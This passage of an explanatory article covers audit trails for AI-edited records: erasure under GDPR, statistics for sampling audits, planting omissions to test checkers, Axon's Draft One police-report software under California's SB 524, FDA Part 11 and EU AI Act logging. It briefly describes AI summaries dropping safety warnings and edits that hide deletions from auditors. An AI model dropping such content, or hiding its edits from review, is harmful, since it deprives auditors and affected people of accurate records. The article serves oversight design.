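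None of this helps if the safety officer never wrote the warning down.

### When the law requires erasure

Keeping an original permanently can conflict with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many situations, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Suppose sentence 22 gives the visitor's name and arrival time, and she asks the company to erase it. The right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so the company may be able to refuse during a dispute about the incident.

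If an organization has to comply with an erasure request, a privacy officer can erase a sentence from a report and from the stored original, and leave a marker in its place with the date and the legal ground. The log keeps the sentence's hash. Later readers will know that something is missing and why, but not whom it concerned. The marker also makes it risky to give a false reason for an erasure, because an auditor can ask to see the request.

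A plain hash may not protect the visitor, however, because short sentences are easy to guess. Someone who knew that the sentence had the form "[name] arrived at [time]" could try 10,000 names with each of the 1,440 minutes in a day, and an ordinary computer can hash those 14.4 million guesses in seconds. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and to erase the number along with the text, which makes guessing hopeless. But proper erasure also destroys some evidence, because nobody can later use the hash to prove that a surviving copy is genuine unless they kept the number too.

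A deleted sentence may also survive in backups on several machines. Some systems encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once.

### Auditing edits and summaries

An auditor can check an edited report by taking the stored original, confirming its hash, applying the logged instructions in order and comparing the result with the current report. If the two match exactly, the log contains every change. Unlike an ordinary comparison program, this method handles moved and merged text. It takes a fraction of a second, so a company can run it on every report and leave its auditors more time to judge whether the reasons given for the changes are true.

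If the manager asks for a one-page summary for the insurer, the auditor has no logged edits to replay and so has to check the summary fact by fact against the original. The clinical checker that worked this way caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission, so a summary that passes may still lack something important.

Every useful summary omits something, so the auditor also needs a standard, set in advance, for what a summary must include. The company could require every incident summary to mention injuries, hazards, warnings and open questions. A summary could then omit the forklift's model number but not the blocked exit, however short it was. A link to the stored original would let the insurer look up the rest.

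Neither audit shows whether the manager asked for one summary or twenty. If the AI system accidentally leaves the warning out of 10% of its drafts, he has a 65% chance of getting at least one such draft in ten attempts, without deleting anything. Drug regulators call a similar trick "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory keeps testing samples until one passes. The FDA prohibits this and expects audit trails to include aborted and incomplete runs. A log of AI summaries should likewise include unused drafts.

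### How many records to audit

When people or an AI checker have to do the work, they can usually examine only a sample. If *r* is the share of edits that hide a deletion, *d* is the chance that the auditor notices one, and *n* is the number of edits in a random sample, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

If 1% of edits hide a deletion, an auditor who checks 300 edits at random, using an exact comparison that catches every deletion, has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, probability of finding at least one. With a checker that catches 24.6% of hidden deletions, the probability is 52%.

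| Edits that hide a deletion | 300 audits, exact comparison | 300 audits, checker that catches 24.6% | Audits this checker needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 98% | About 240 |
| 1% | 95% | 52% | About 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 7% | About 12,000 |

A clean result also means less when the checker is weak. If an exact comparison of 300 edits finds nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% hide a deletion. If the weaker checker finds nothing, she can only say the share is below about 4%.

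Audits that find one hidden deletion can still miss most of the others. If a company makes 10,000 edits and 100 of them hide a deletion, 300 exact audits will find three on average. The weaker checker will find fewer than one in the same number of audits. If it flags 2.7% of complete records, as it did with clinical notes, it will also raise about eight false alarms.

Auditors are much more likely to find hidden deletions if they know which edits to check. Suppose that 80 of the 100 hidden deletions are in the 1,000 edits to reports about injuries. If auditors check 300 of those 1,000 edits, even the weak checker has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one deletion. Some audits should still be random, because if they always target injury reports, a dishonest editor can work out which reports are safe to alter.

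### Planting omissions to test the auditor

The 24.6% figure comes from one checker and one set of clinical notes. An organisation needs to measure its own auditors, and it can do so by planting omissions:

1. Someone other than the auditor copies finished summaries that include all the important facts, and removes one fact from each copy.
2. They mix the copies into the auditor's normal work.
3. Afterwards they count how many the auditor caught, and withdraw the copies so that nobody relies on them.

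Suppose the auditor catches 25 of 100 planted omissions and also finds 10 genuine ones. The best estimate is that there were 40 genuine omissions, of which the auditor missed 30. But the true catch rate could plausibly be from 18% to 34%, which puts the total number of genuine omissions between roughly 30 and 60. Even an auditor who catches 30 out of 30 planted omissions could have a miss rate of nearly 10%.

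The estimate also depends on whether the planted omissions are as hard to find as the real ones. The clinical checker caught none of the omissions in which the fact survived elsewhere in the note, so a test that planted only complete removals would overstate how well the checker works. FDA says firms should review audit trails in a way that ensures "the reliability of the review is proven". It doesn't explain how to prove this, but planting omissions would be one way.

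Draft One, a program from the US company Axon that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, already includes a planted-error test. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police agency can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must remove before they can submit the report. This tests whether officers have read the draft, but not whether they would notice an omission, which requires remembering what happened at the scene. To test for that, the software would have to withhold a fact from the draft and check whether the officer restored it.

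Another optional setting, meant to prevent careless approval, requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting a draft. Axon counts deleted words as changes, except for the planted errors and the software's own placeholders. In a 400-word draft, an officer could therefore meet the 10% requirement by deleting two or three true sentences.

### California's law on AI-written police reports

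Until recently, nobody could check what an officer had deleted from a report drafted by Draft One, Axon's AI software for writing police reports. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the software did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and their lawyers.

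Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, so the software's version and the officer's version should count as two records. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its reply is convincing because an officer can testify about his own earlier wording, while only the saved draft can show what the software wrote.

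The logs also didn't record what an officer had changed in a draft, only that he had requested it and signed a statement accepting responsibility for it. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't list its Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for its wording.

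California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The original bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would have required much fuller records of deletions than California's current law, *Penal Code section 13663*.

| | Bill as introduced | Law in force |
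|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | All drafts before the final report | The first AI draft |
| Edits to keep | Every change made to the AI's text | None |
| People named in the audit trail | Whoever used the AI and whoever changed the report | Whoever used the AI |
| Footage | Identified in the audit trail | Identified in the audit trail |

Suppose the AI's first draft says that a neighbour saw the officer shove a man, and the final report doesn't mention the neighbour. Under the law in force, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as the report, so a defence lawyer who obtains both can see that the neighbour is missing. However, the required records don't show whether the officer or a supervisor removed the sentence, when, or why. The officer must sign a statement that the facts in the report are true and correct, but that can be so even if the report leaves out the neighbour.

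The law is weaker still if the software never mentioned the neighbour, because the first draft and the final report would both leave the neighbour out and only the recording would show the omission. The audit trail must identify the recording, but this section of the code doesn't require the agency to keep the recording as long as the report, or require anyone to compare the versions. Public scrutiny won't make up for this, because California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF found when it requested them.

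The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), a July analysis of the bill, summarises the arguments for and against it. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that prosecutors rely almost entirely on police reports, and that AI-written ones may miss important information. The Peace Officers Research Association of California objected to the labour, training and storage costs of keeping all drafts, although by then the bill required keeping only the first. It also feared that people would mistake a clerical error in keeping drafts for deliberate concealment. That fear is a good reason to have the software save drafts automatically, so that officers can't forget to.

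The public defenders also said Draft One already had everything the bill required, whereas EFF said the product couldn't comply. EFF seems to have been right about drafts, because Axon then announced a new feature for keeping them, planned for December 2025. The feature is off by default, so a Californian agency has to switch it on. A second setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the recordings behind it. Axon warns agencies not to use that setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings, because a Californian agency that did so could break the law by accident.

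The feature saves the AI's original text but none of the officer's edits. It also doesn't save the notes that an officer can type or dictate before the software writes the draft, although the audit trail shows that notes were entered. If an officer used a note to have the neighbour left out, the saved first draft might already omit him, and the note would be gone. Officers can also choose a draft of about 200 words or one of 600 to 800, and the shorter draft has to leave out more.

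Axon comes closer to good practice on erasure. When a court order or similar process expunges a report from Axon's own records system, the software also deletes the drafts, and new audit entries record when drafts are deleted. But if an agency redacts only part of a report to seal it, the software deletes the whole original draft, which destroys much more than privacy requires. Erasing the same passage from the draft and leaving a marker would protect the person equally well.

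### Electronic records in US drug regulation

The strictest of these rules about deletion, Part 11 of the US regulations on food and drugs, took effect in August 1997, long before AI editing. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* gives the current text, which applies where an organisation controls access to its own record system. Computers must "independently record" the date and time of actions that create, modify or delete a record in an audit trail, which the organisation must keep at least as long as the record. Changes must not obscure earlier information.

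If this rule covered the warehouse's incident report, the manager could still remove the warning, but the audit trail would show the deletion and the original sentence would have to stay legible. The clause doesn't require a reason for each deletion, though FDA, in its guidance, asks for one when a laboratory reprocesses a result.

FDA enforces Part 11 less strictly than it is written. After companies complained about the cost, the agency announced in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that it didn't intend to enforce the audit-trail clause while it reconsidered the rule. Its 2018 guidance still referred to that policy as current. Companies still can't delete records freely, because the separate rules for each type of record remain in force and often require complete data. The 2018 guidance also says that it isn't acceptable to store records in a way that allows manipulation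 "without creating a permanent record".

The rules address two kinds of omission that an audit trail can't detect. The first is a page that someone throws away before its data is entered into a computer. The FDA suggests issuing numbered blank forms and accounting for each one afterwards, so that a missing form leaves a gap in the numbering. It also rejects the practice of jotting data on loose paper and discarding the paper after copying the figures. The second is a selective printout. A chart of a chemical analysis may stop just before the peak that reveals a contaminant, so a laboratory using instruments that produce such charts has to keep the full electronic record as well.

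Part 11, FDA's rule on electronic records, uses the word "operator", and its drafters weren't thinking of AI systems. If an AI system edits records through an employee's account, the audit trail will attribute its deletions to the employee. FDA already objects to shared logins because they don't identify who acted. By the same reasoning, an AI system should have its own account, and the log should name the person who instructed it to make the edit.

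A log of deletions can't reveal an omission when the missing information was never in the record. On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*). The firm said it hadn't known that the law required it to validate its manufacturing process, because its AI tool never mentioned the requirement (Outsourced Pharma 2026). A checklist of legal requirements, written by someone who knew them, would have exposed the gap.

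### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more industries but requires much less detail. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, throughout the system's lifetime. The Act lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features.

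Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention recording deleted content, giving reasons for deletions or storing originals. A log could therefore record that an AI system edited an incident report at 14:10, but not that it deleted sentence 23. A regulator could argue that a system which loses safety warnings presents a risk, so its log should make such losses traceable, but the article doesn't specify how much detail the log would need.

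Companies that supply or use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Many records are kept for much longer. If a dispute about the warehouse began a year after the incident, the company might lawfully have deleted the log while keeping the edited report.

Many editing tools may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, but a tool that only drafts reports might not be covered. The Act also exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or polish work that a person has already finished. A company could describe a tool that shortens incident reports this way, even if the shortening removes a warning.

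None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as those in policing and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
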